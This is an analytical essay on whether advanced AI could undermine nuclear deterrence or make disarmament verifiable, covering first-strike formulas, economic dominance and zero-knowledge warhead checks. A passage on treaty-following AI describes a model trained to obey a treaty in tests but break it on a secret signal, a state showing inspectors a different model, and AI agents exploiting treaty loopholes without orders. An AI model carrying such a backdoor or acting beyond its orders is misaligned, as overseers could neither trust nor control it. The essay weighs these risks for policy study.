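Even a large military lead threatens a rival's deterrent only if the rival cannot respond in time. A window of vulnerability is a period in which one side could disarm another that has not yet repaired its defences. Suppose the leader needs time a to field a new capability, the rival needs time d to notice the project and then time r to respond. If all the times start when the project does, the length of the window is:

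Window = d + r − a

A negative result means the rival is ready before the leader, so no window opens. Two of the timescales in the table are real, and the other numbers are invented. The first American Columbia-class missile submarine should take 11 years, from its formal start in 2020 to 2031, and the Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome would take three years to build.

| Leader's project | Time to build (a) | Time before the rival notices (d) | Rival's response and time needed (r) | Window |
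|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile shield | 3 years | None | New submarines, 11 years | 8 years |
| Missile shield | 3 years | None | More missiles, 2 years | None |
| Software that finds launchers | 3 months | 1 year | Decoys, 6 months | 15 months |
| Software that finds launchers | 3 months | None | Decoys, 6 months | 3 months |

Fast takeoff is dangerous mainly when it speeds up only one side. If AI made both countries ten times faster, the eight-year window in the first row would shrink to less than ten months. If it helped only the leader, the window would grow to almost eleven years. Secrecy also matters, because most of the window in the third row comes from the year in which the rival does not know it has a problem.

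Nuclear forces are among the slowest things states build. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and the United States plans to use its Columbia-class submarines until late in the century. Generous and colleagues argue that such planning relied on science moving at a predictable pace, and that AI will end this predictability. They doubt that the United States could always repair its existing systems in time, and suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the country developed but chose not to deploy. They concede that this could lead to a destabilising arms race.

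*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a historical reason to worry about rapid advances. Intercontinental missiles arrived in stages, slowly enough for each side to protect itself against the other's progress. If the United States had suddenly acquired a fully developed missile force in the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union would still have relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified their forces, and the Soviets to attack before the United States could.

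The Soviet response to American submarine tracking is also a real case of slow adaptation. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit, because American intelligence learned to track submarines and mobile missiles. According to Winter-Levy's summary of their work for 80,000 Hours, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them, which gave the US Navy an advantage at times between the 1960s and the 1980s.

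The Soviet navy could have easily corrected at least one mistake, without new technology, by sending submarines on patrol at irregular times. IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* quotes a Russian account that one class of missile submarine left on a strict schedule. This helped American forces track those submarines very effectively in the 1970s.

It is uncertain how much the United States could really do. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects their opponents to object to how often they describe American abilities with words like "likely" and "could have". Winter-Levy says that the advantage never amounted to the ability to carry out a splendid first strike. The case is still a reason not to assume that a threatened state will always adapt, since one of the two best-armed countries in the world failed for years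 to fix an obvious weakness.

The leader can also be slow. Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind any technical breakthrough, which lengthens *a* in the formula. A country might take a week to invent a way to find mobile launchers and then two years to decide whether to trust it. By then, its rival might have built decoys.

### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

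*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* asks whether the United States could undermine each rival's deterrent with a large enough AI lead, and gives three different answers.

A US lead in AI would probably not end nuclear risk with China. China has fewer warheads and less developed forces than Russia, but it has its own AI industry. It could use AI to protect its leaders from manipulation, automate its factories and invent new weapons. It would need to keep up only enough to leave the United States unacceptably unsure that a first strike would work. That uncertainty would give China time to build more secure forces, which would in turn give it more time.

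Russia has a much larger and more varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and armed forces will become obsolete unless another country, such as China, supplies it with computing power and advanced models. Its influence from oil, gas and trade would shrink as American and Chinese output grew rapidly, leaving it with nuclear threats, which are of little use for anything except survival. According to the essay, the United States might then only have to outgrow and outlast Russia until it was vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was.

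The remaining nuclear powers would be the easiest to overcome. Missile defence would have a better chance against their smaller arsenals, most have fewer kinds of launcher, and they generally depend more on other countries. The essay cites China's influence over North Korea through coal and food. It predicts that economic weakness alone could eventually turn these states into vassals.

These judgements are most convincing about China, provided the American lead is no more than a year or two. They put too little weight on simple countermeasures. Russia does not need advanced AI to build decoys, dig tunnels or change its patrol schedules, and its arsenal is large enough to survive many mistakes. The North Korean example also weakens the essay's argument, because China's control over coal and food has not stopped North Korea from building about 60 warheads.

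Another problem with the comparison to the Soviet Union is that outgrowing a nuclear power might end its influence long before it ends the danger from its weapons. Russia still has an enormous arsenal partly because it inherited most of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons after the 1991 collapse. If Russia itself collapsed, it would have thousands of warheads and perhaps no government able to control them.

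### Economic growth as a route to dominance

A country could also become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and describes its conclusions as tentative. When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. After AGI, larger economies might grow at a faster percentage rate and so extend their lead, because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output.

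Forethought illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose one economy starts at 2, the other at 1, and k is 0.01 a year. The larger economy is twice the size of the smaller one at first, three times after 25 years, six times after 40 and eleven times after 45. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output after 50 years, so it can only describe part of the process. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

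Trade weakens this argument. If the rest of the world trades freely, it behaves more like one large economy and can outgrow a single country. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, or a trading bloc that has it. The United States has about a quarter, and with its allies it already has more than half. Forethought thinks an AI lead could raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. Cutting off trade would also be expensive because no country makes everything it needs, but a country whose economy doubled every year could quickly recover.

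The most serious objection is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. They could buy its products and take them apart, steal its designs, or train their own models on the output of its AI. Much of the new industry might also be outside the leading country. For example, American AI systems could teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. American companies would want to sell this kind of help even if their government did not want them to. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

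A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and leaks would decline sharply if AI systems did all the sensitive research in a few months, because no humans would know the secrets. In that case, the commenter says, even a small country with a large enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

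Forethought deliberately sets aside the question of whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, which is where nuclear weapons matter most. A nuclear power that could see itself becoming irrelevant would have years to make threats, and slow growth would give it more time than a sudden military breakthrough.

The leader's economy would also have to grow a great deal before it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Defending with orbiting interceptors costs about 50 times as much as attacking, so a leader spending the same share of its income as its rival would need an economy more than 50 times as large to win. Even that might not be enough, since North Korea holds out against the United States and South Korea, which together have about a thousand times its economic power, according to Winter-Levy.

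### Taking concessions one at a time

A leader could try to avoid a nuclear crisis by keeping each demand too small to seem worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses Taiwan as an example. The United States might gradually build overwhelming conventional forces in the region while using propaganda to persuade the Chinese elite that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat. It could also use small, deniable attacks to slow its rivals' industry and research, so that its lead kept growing.

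But nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a nuclear war. The essay itself says that leaders may react to threats to their regime, domestic politics or an insult, so they might accept a great deal of harm and then respond violently to something minor. If each of 20 demands had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the total risk would be about 18%.

The leader's AI would have to predict or manipulate the decisions of a few people on the other side. According to the essay, very advanced AI is likely to be extremely persuasive to someone without AI help, but leaders are likely to have their own AI advisers. They would trust these advisers more, and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. This seems reasonable where the target has good AI, as China does. AI advisers would give a government much less protection if they ran on models built by the country trying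 to manipulate it.

Piecemeal pressure is probably the most realistic route to dominance because it needs no perfect weapon, but it might never get rivals to disarm. A country could give up markets, allies and even disputed territory and still refuse to give up the nuclear weapons that kept its government in power, because those weapons would matter more to it as it lost more.

### When a leader would decide to strike

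If a rival would not give up its weapons, the leader would have to decide whether to destroy them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple condition for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

V is the value to the attacker of a successful strike, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. D is the damage to the attacker if the strike fails, and I is the loss the attacker takes from launching it, whether or not it succeeds. The condition compares the expected result of attacking, πV − (1 − π)D − I, with leaving things as they are, which counts as zero.

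The table sets I at 0 and D at 100. Its last column adds a 10% chance that the attacker's whole plan rests on a mistake, such as overlooking a hidden group of launchers, in which case the strike fails.

| Estimated chance of success (π) | Prize needed | Prize needed with a 10% chance of a hidden mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 122 |
| 82% | 22 | 36 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 23.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 12.2 |
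| 99.9% | 0.1 | 11.2 |

As the chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, the prize needed to justify a strike falls from 11.1 to 1.0. A leader who had shown restraint for years might therefore become willing to strike after a fairly small technical improvement. But a 10% chance of a hidden mistake keeps the required prize above 11, however good the weapons become. A decisive leader's choice to strike therefore depends less on the accuracy of its missiles than on how much it trusts its information about the enemy.

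D also varies between leaders. A commenter under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that dispersed AI systems could be restored from backups after a war, so an AI might accept losses that no human government would. The essay's author agrees, and adds that a state with automated factories would need its civilians less and might take more risks with their lives. If D were 20 instead of 100, a leader would need a prize of only 2.2 to make a strike with a 90% chance of success worthwhile.

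The condition also treats waiting as safe, which it may not be in a crisis. If the leader thinks there is a chance q that the enemy will attack first and do the same damage, the formula becomes:

V > (I + (1 − π − q)D) / π

With I at 0, π at 90% and q at 10%, the required prize falls to zero, so fear alone would be enough to justify an attack. Outside a crisis, the leader has good reason to wait because its weapons are improving and its economy is growing, while the state that is falling behind has less and less time to act.

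Tan uses this formula mainly to contrast nuclear deterrence with the race to build AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a state avoids D by not attacking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. An uncontrolled AGI would ruin both sides whoever built it, so staying behind would not protect a state. The size of the disaster appears in both sides' calculations and cancels out. Tan concludes that states could rationally deploy AGI even when they expected it to be bad for them, and calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

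The argument depends on a very strong assumption, which is that the first country to build AGI dominates the second completely, with no credible threat of retaliation. Whether AGI would do this to a nuclear power is exactly what people disagree about. The model itself shows how much the assumption matters. If S is the share of the prize that goes to the country in second place, a country prefers to go first only when the prize exceeds:

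V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

In this formula, I is the investment in AGI and π is the chance that the AGI is safe. Raising S from 0 to 0.4 makes the required prize five times as large, and at 0.5 going first has no advantage. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the prize. A second-strike force that survived AGI would have some of the same effect, since the country in second place would at least keep its territory and government.

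Winter-Levy notes that governments know what nuclear war looks like, while nobody knows how bad losing a race to AGI would be. That uncertainty should also make a leader more reluctant to risk losing cities by attempting a disarming strike.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test of a single leader is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates that period from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

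The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less influence than its leaders had hoped. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes how Stalin, fearing that the Americans would use the bomb to pressure him, adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Soviets became more stubborn about the postwar settlement because they did not want to seem weak. Negotiations to put atomic energy under international control began in 1946 and failed. The United States also could not stop the Soviet bomb programme, which Stalin had turned into a crash project two weeks after Hiroshima.

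Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe to signal that he might defend it with nuclear weapons, although those aircraft were not equipped to carry them. The monopoly also gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. It helped protect allies but did almost nothing to make the Soviet Union give anything up.

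Some Americans wanted to wage preventive war while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that the idea had support among senior officers. In 1947, the official board that evaluated the Bikini nuclear tests said the United States must be prepared to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this change in policy and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. The change was never adopted, and Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

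Morality and public opinion were part of the reason, but the United States also lacked the power to win quickly. The *Harmon Report* (1949), a military study of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, estimated that it could kill up to 2.7 million people and harm another 4 million. According to Gentile's account of the report, the attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and it might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. In the war plan approved that December, American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe anyway, according to Holloway. The war would then have continued much like the Second World War.

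In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy uses this period as evidence that a state with an enormous advantage may not use it. The example is only partly convincing because the United States had a small number of bombs and expected to lose most of Europe if it used them, so it had no splendid first strike to turn down. Truman's restraint is fairly weak evidence of what a president would do with a 99% chance of disarming every rival while suffering almost no harm.

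The period is better evidence about how long a monopoly lasts and how rivals respond to one. The American monopoly ended after four years, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. Two of the most prominent public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet test. General Orvil Anderson lost his command for recommending it, and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Both men were essentially arguing that one dominant power could end the nuclear danger, at a time when the United States was losing the position that might have allowed it to try.

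### The risks that would remain

The first danger is that a nuclear war breaks out before the leader achieves dominance. Even a perfectly successful disarming strike would probably amount to a nuclear war, since Winter-Levy expects it to involve hundreds and potentially thousands of nuclear weapons. A leader could end nuclear risk without a nuclear war only if its rivals gave up their arsenals, or if it could destroy or disable those arsenals without using nuclear weapons.

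Whether dominance by a single leader would be worth the danger of the transition depends on how risky the alternative is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 0.3% chance of starting each year in a world of several powers and a 0.03% chance under a decisive leader. Over seventy years, the risk with several powers is 19%, so dominance would reduce the total risk only if the transition had less than about a 17% chance of causing a nuclear war. If the annual risk with several powers is 0.1% instead, the transition's risk has to be below about 5%. The case for dominance is therefore weakest if the present balance is already fairly safe.

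Dominance also would not prevent every use of nuclear weapons. The United States, the only country to have used them in war, did so when no other country had any. A decisive leader might use one against a rebellion, or against a state it suspected of secretly building a bomb, and nobody could retaliate. The leader would have to keep watching for such projects as long as it wanted to remain the only nuclear power. A war of this kind would probably be much smaller than one between great powers, so dominance could reduce the expected harm more than it reduced the chance of nuclear use.

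The leader's own weapons could become dangerous if its government split. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, including his link to the Soviet nuclear command. In a civil war, two factions could each hold part of the arsenal without knowing which orders the other's crews would obey. Deterrence between them would be weak, since they would be fighting over the same cities and might have no secure forces.

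AI could make a coup easier and more tempting. Forethought suggests that a small group could use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy without many people's cooperation. The group could then block the sales and leaks that would otherwise spread the country's technology. The group most able to make dominance permanent might therefore be one that had seized power illegally.

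A decisive lead in AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war but also bring tyranny. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might allow an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Past dictatorships had to fear foreign enemies, disloyal soldiers and popular revolts, but a leader with that advantage and loyal machines might not. Anyone who cares about how people live, and not only about preventing nuclear war, has to ask whether the lower risk is worth a regime that might never end.

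A coalition of democracies would be a less frightening leader, but its members would have to stay united. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners can then do the same to the remaining 25. Coalition members might avoid this if they shared an ideology or could use AI to make binding promises to each other. Otherwise, they would become rivals again, and several would probably still have nuclear weapons.

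## Whether AI could make nuclear disarmament verifiable and lasting

Rivals that cannot defeat each other could still end the danger of nuclear war by agreeing to give up their nuclear weapons. This would require neither a disarming strike nor submission to a dominant power. But each side would fear that the other had kept a few warheads or would rebuild its arsenal in the next crisis. Advanced AI might ease both fears by checking compliance more thoroughly than human inspectors can and by letting governments make promises they cannot later break.

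### Nuclear treaties in late 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspectors stopped visiting bases in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Seven months later, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China were all trying to upgrade their arsenals, partly by deploying more long-range weapons. He warned of a more dangerous era unless they accepted new restraints.

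China never joined New START and has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its arsenal, which is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An equal limit set at the American level would let China have six times as many warheads as it has now, while a limit set at China's level would require Russia to scrap 86% of its stockpile. A treaty among the three would have to set unequal limits or require much deeper cuts from the United States and Russia than from China.

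Even a statement of principle can take years to negotiate. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, recalls that the United States worked for a couple of years to get China to join a 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear use. He would not call the result an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting.

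### Agreeing on terms and counting warheads

A treaty among nine nuclear states has to set ceilings, timetables and inspection rights for each. AI could search thousands of combinations for one that every government prefers to no treaty. If rivals trusted similar forecasts, as Kreps hopes, they would also argue from the same predictions. But an acceptable combination may not exist. If North Korea missed an AI boom, for example, it would have even more reason to keep its weapons. Disarmament could therefore become easier to verify but less attractive to the weakest nuclear powers.

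AI could also check a draft treaty for loopholes. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, warns that a state's AI agents might exploit them whether or not the government ordered them to. A government that finds a loophole in its own favour has a reason to keep quiet about it, so each side would want to check the draft with its own AI system.

Past treaties mostly avoided counting warheads directly. Inspectors could instead count silos, submarines and bombers, which are large and distinctive, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). Counting these does not account for warheads in storage, which by Kristensen and Korda's estimates make up about 59% of the world's usable warheads.

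A government could use a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, to declare its stored warheads without giving its rival a list of targets. The government records each warhead's type and location, adds a secret random number, and runs the entry through a function that turns it into a short code. The rival receives only the codes. When inspectors pick a code, the government reveals the entry behind it. The inspectors confirm that the entry produces the same code, then visit the site. The government cannot change an entry after sending its code, because the changed entry would produce a different code.

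*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that combines such commitments with proofs that let a state show it is obeying the treaty without disclosing sensitive details. The prototype supports a Russian cryptographic standard. A version for more than two countries is future work, and adapting it to China or India would require learning how they manage their warheads.

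Random checks are an effective way to find false entries in such a list. If one entry in twenty were false, inspecting 60 at random would expose at least one false entry 95% of the time. But random checks cannot find warheads that the government never listed. To look for those, inspectors would have to compare the list with all the plutonium and enriched uranium the country has ever made.

AI could help verify disarmament by reconstructing decades of reactor operations from old records and satellite images, but it could not recover measurements that nobody took. If a country made 100 tonnes of plutonium and the best reconstruction were accurate to 1%, the uncertainty would be one tonne, enough for about 200 warheads at 5 kg each.

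### Checking a warhead without looking inside

Inspectors who watch a country dismantle a warhead need to know that it is real and not a decoy. The country cannot let them look inside, because the design is secret and could help other countries build warheads.

Inspectors can test each object for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002, but it tells a cheat exactly which tests a fake has to pass. Comparing each object with a known warhead is harder to fool, but it requires measuring the secret design. Earlier systems protected the measurements with an "information barrier", a computer that shows only a green or red light. However, the host might rig the computer to show green, or the inspector might rig it to record the data.

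*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never measures the secret information. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and both buckets in a pair hold the same secret number of marbles. Bob inspects nine pairs, which makes him fairly sure that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. Bob cannot work out that number because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

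In the warhead test, bubbles take the place of marbles. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example by taking one from a missile on active duty.
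2. While the inspector is out of the room, the host prepares a set of detectors for each warhead. The host exposes them to neutrons until they hold a "negative" of the reference warhead's image, with more bubbles wherever the warhead blocks more neutrons.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the test and randomly decides which set of detectors goes with which warhead, including the reference.
4. The host fires neutrons through each warhead into its detectors, while both sides monitor the beam.
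5. Both sides count the bubbles. If a warhead matches the reference, its image and the negative cancel out, and every detector shows the number it would have shown with nothing in the way.

For example, suppose a detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in front of it, and the reference object has an inch of steel there, which stops 44% of the neutrons. The host preloads 528 bubbles and the test adds 672, for a total of 1,200. If a fake has aluminium there instead, only 27% of the neutrons stop, so the test adds 876 bubbles and the total is 1,404. Random variation is typically about √1,200, or 35 bubbles, so an excess of 204 is very unlikely to be chance. A genuine object produces 1,200 plus or minus random noise in every detector. The inspector could have predicted that without running the test, and so learns nothing about the design.

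A dishonest host could prepare a negative that matches its fake, but it does not know where the inspector will use it. Suppose there are n objects including the reference, and β is the chance that an object passes with the wrong negative. Under the host's best strategy, its chance of escaping detection in one round is at most:

1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a 10% chance (β) that the detector misses a fake, a cheat has a 19% chance of escaping detection. A second independent round cuts that to 3.6%. With only two objects and perfect detectors, each round halves the cheat's chances, and Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

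Philippe and colleagues tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a black cover. Using seven detectors, they compared a reference pattern with one identical copy and four altered versions. The method confirmed when an object was practically identical to the reference and could detect when one differed significantly. The test demonstrates the principle well, but it used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

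In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories, which helps develop American nuclear weapons, found more serious problems. The test shows only that the objects match each other, so if the reference is an empty container, a hundred more empty containers will pass. Somebody has to establish by other means that the reference is genuine and guard it between inspections.

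A failed test is also dangerous for an honest host, because a pattern that doesn't cancel out reveals part of the warhead's design. A slightly misplaced warhead could cause such a failure. Even errors too small to fail a test could gradually leak information if they recurred over many inspections.

Marleau and colleagues also worry that a single measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. That seems manageable, since testing all 12,187 of the world's warheads five times each, at an hour per test, would take one machine running continuously about seven years, and ten machines less than a year. Guarding the references and tracking each warhead through dismantlement may well be harder.

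AI would contribute little during the inspection itself, because the test is trustworthy partly because it uses no computers. AI would be more useful beforehand, for designing fake warheads and checking whether the test detects them. It could also search years of video from storage sites for broken seals or swapped containers. But as AI improved, it would also get better at extracting secrets from small information leaks, so the tests would have to become more precise.

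### Hidden warheads and the punishment of cheats

A warhead is small enough to fit in a truck, and a cellar or a little shielding makes its radiation very hard to detect from a distance. AI would therefore have to look for indirect signs, such as unusual guards, purchases or staff transfers. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a country is hiding warheads, and they run a search that would find 90% of hidden stockpiles and almost never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%, which may still be too high for a government that is about to destroy its last weapon.

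Hidden warheads become more important as declared arsenals shrink. Twenty secret warheads would hardly matter to a country with 3,700 of its own, but they would give their owner a monopoly in a disarmed world. Verification therefore has to be best at the end of disarmament, when the remaining warheads are hardest to find.

The same detection technology would help an attacker. If a treaty cut the 100 mobile launchers in the earlier example to ten, the attacker's chance of destroying them all would rise from 13% to 82%, even if it learned nothing new about where they were. Inspections that revealed their locations would raise that chance further. Partial disarmament could therefore make a first strike more tempting, unless the states gave up their most survivable weapons last.

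Careful treaty design could reduce this danger. Inspectors could count warheads in storage without learning where the mobile launchers are, and visit submarines in port without following them to sea. Sealed declarations also help, because each inspection reveals only a few locations. A search for undeclared weapons is much harder to limit this way, because inspectors would need access to almost anywhere.

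Finding a violation is useful only if someone responds. If a government would gain G by cheating undetected and lose L if caught, cheating is unattractive only when the chance of being caught exceeds G / (G + L). If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a better than 90% chance of catching it. AI could raise that chance and assemble evidence quickly, but other governments would still have to impose the penalty. With no nuclear weapons of their own, they might hesitate to confront a country that had just been found to have some.

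### A race to rearm

Thomas Schelling argued that countries that had given up their nuclear weapons would race to rebuild them in a crisis. They would still know how to make a bomb, so each government would worry that its rival had already started. The winner could threaten or attack the loser before the loser had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Automated production would probably make a nuclear arms race faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that once robots can replace factory workers, industrial output could double every few years or even months. Nuclear arsenals could then grow as much as the rest of industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely if arsenals became orders of magnitude larger.

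The table uses invented numbers for two equally capable countries. One secretly starts to rearm, and the other starts rearming as soon as it notices.

| Situation | Time to first warhead | Output after that | Rival notices after | Warning before first warhead | Cheater's warheads when rival has its first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 12 months | 2 a month | 3 months | 9 months | 7 |
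| Production ten times faster | 1.2 months | 20 a month | 3 months | None | 61 |
| Production and detection both ten times faster | 1.2 months | 20 a month | 9 days | 27 days | 7 |

If AI speeds up only warhead production, the cheater will already have dozens of warheads when its rival discovers the project. If detection speeds up equally, the cheater's final lead is no larger than before, but the time for diplomacy shrinks from nine months to 27 days. With so little time, governments might keep factories ready to start at once and plan to bomb the other side's factories at the first sign of activity.

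The ability to rearm could also discourage cheating, because a country that cheated would expect its rivals to rearm and catch up. This works best if countries can hide and disperse their factories so that a few early warheads cannot destroy them all. It resembles ordinary deterrence with factories in place of missiles, and it raises many of the same worries about a first strike.

The most promising way to slow a race to rearm is to control nuclear material. A country that has stored its old plutonium can reuse it quickly, but one that has disposed of it needs reactors or enrichment plants to produce new material before it can build bombs. Those facilities are much easier to find than warheads. AI could speed up their construction, so inspectors would also have to monitor the machines and materials used to build them.

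### Treaties that AI would carry out

Inspections can show that a government is obeying a treaty today, but not that it will obey next year. This is one form of the commitment problem that can lead rivals to war. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could provide "commitment technology". Two countries could verifiably constrain their automated armed forces to obey a treaty, or let third-party "treaty bots" enforce it. The agreement could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

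In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also write that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, citing Jim Baker's chapter "Machines and order" in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026). They expect this to create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation.

*Treaty-Following AI* develops the more modest version of the idea, in which states build AI agents that carry out their government's orders unless an order would violate a particular treaty. To achieve disarmament this way, rival governments might agree on a treaty that bans making nuclear weapons, and let each other confirm that the AI systems running their factories, laboratories and transport follow it. If a later president ordered a warhead factory to reopen, the systems would refuse to buy the materials or operate the machines.

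Each government would need to trust its rival's AI to refuse orders that break the treaty, and its own AI to refuse no other orders. A developer could train a model to respect the treaty in every test but break it when it received a secret signal. A state could show inspectors one model and run another. A hacker who corrupted the system's information could make it refuse lawful orders during an invasion or classify a bomb factory as a medical isotope plant. If one country had written the software for both, the other would have to consider whether it secretly favored the country that wrote it.

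Tamper-evident hardware could help with some of this. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) proposes building verification mechanisms into AI chips, such as an activity log that reveals any tampering. He thinks that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on very large AI training projects would mostly involve problems that nuclear arms control has already solved. But proving how much computing a data centre has done is easier than proving that a model will refuse an order it has never received.

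Another weakness is that a treaty-following system can restrain only the work it controls. The United States built its first nuclear weapons in the 1940s without AI. A government could keep a few hundred loyal engineers and old-fashioned machines outside the system. The commitment would be strongest in an economy so automated that nobody could organise a weapons programme without AI, and weakest in the early years after transformative AI arrives.

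Treaty bots would need enough force to defeat a major power in order to punish it for breaking the agreement. Anyone who could control or corrupt them would then be close to becoming the decisive leader that the treaty was meant to make unnecessary.

Making the agreement last would also be difficult. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) divides the problem of making institutions extremely stable into preserving information, carrying out intentions and preventing disruption. AI may be well suited to the first, because digital copies of a treaty and of the AI guarding it do not age. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could store a loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Preventing disruption is harder for a disarmament treaty, because a country that never signed could build nuclear weapons while the treaty still barred its signatories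 from building their own in response.

An exit clause would avoid that problem but bring back the fear that a country could leave and rearm. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. With automated factories, three months could be enough to build an arsenal. A treaty might instead allow all members to rearm together if inspectors found a violation, but a false alarm would start the arms race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

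The same technology could also make threats irrevocable. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a country could bind itself to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if doing so harmed it. That might strengthen deterrence, but leaders would lose the chance to stop a war that began by mistake. If two rivals each made an unbreakable threat over the same territory, neither could back down.

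### Why AI itself is hard to limit

If AI can find submarines or improve missile defence, a nuclear agreement may also need to restrict AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and because it is part of so many systems that inspectors could not check one use without learning about many others.

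Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it has a narrow range of uses, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors of an advanced AI model might need to see its code, training data and uses, which could expose both commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

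Baker's proposal is more compatible with their view than it first seems, because he would inspect specialised chips used for very large projects. The dead zone mainly affects limits on what finished software does. A treaty might be able to cap the computing power that a military research project uses but have no way to stop someone from adapting a civilian ocean-mapping model to look for submarines.

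Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable instead of limiting it. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree to put digital watermarks in military AI systems, run them on separate hardware and make the systems' decisions easier to audit. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy its military technology. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders.

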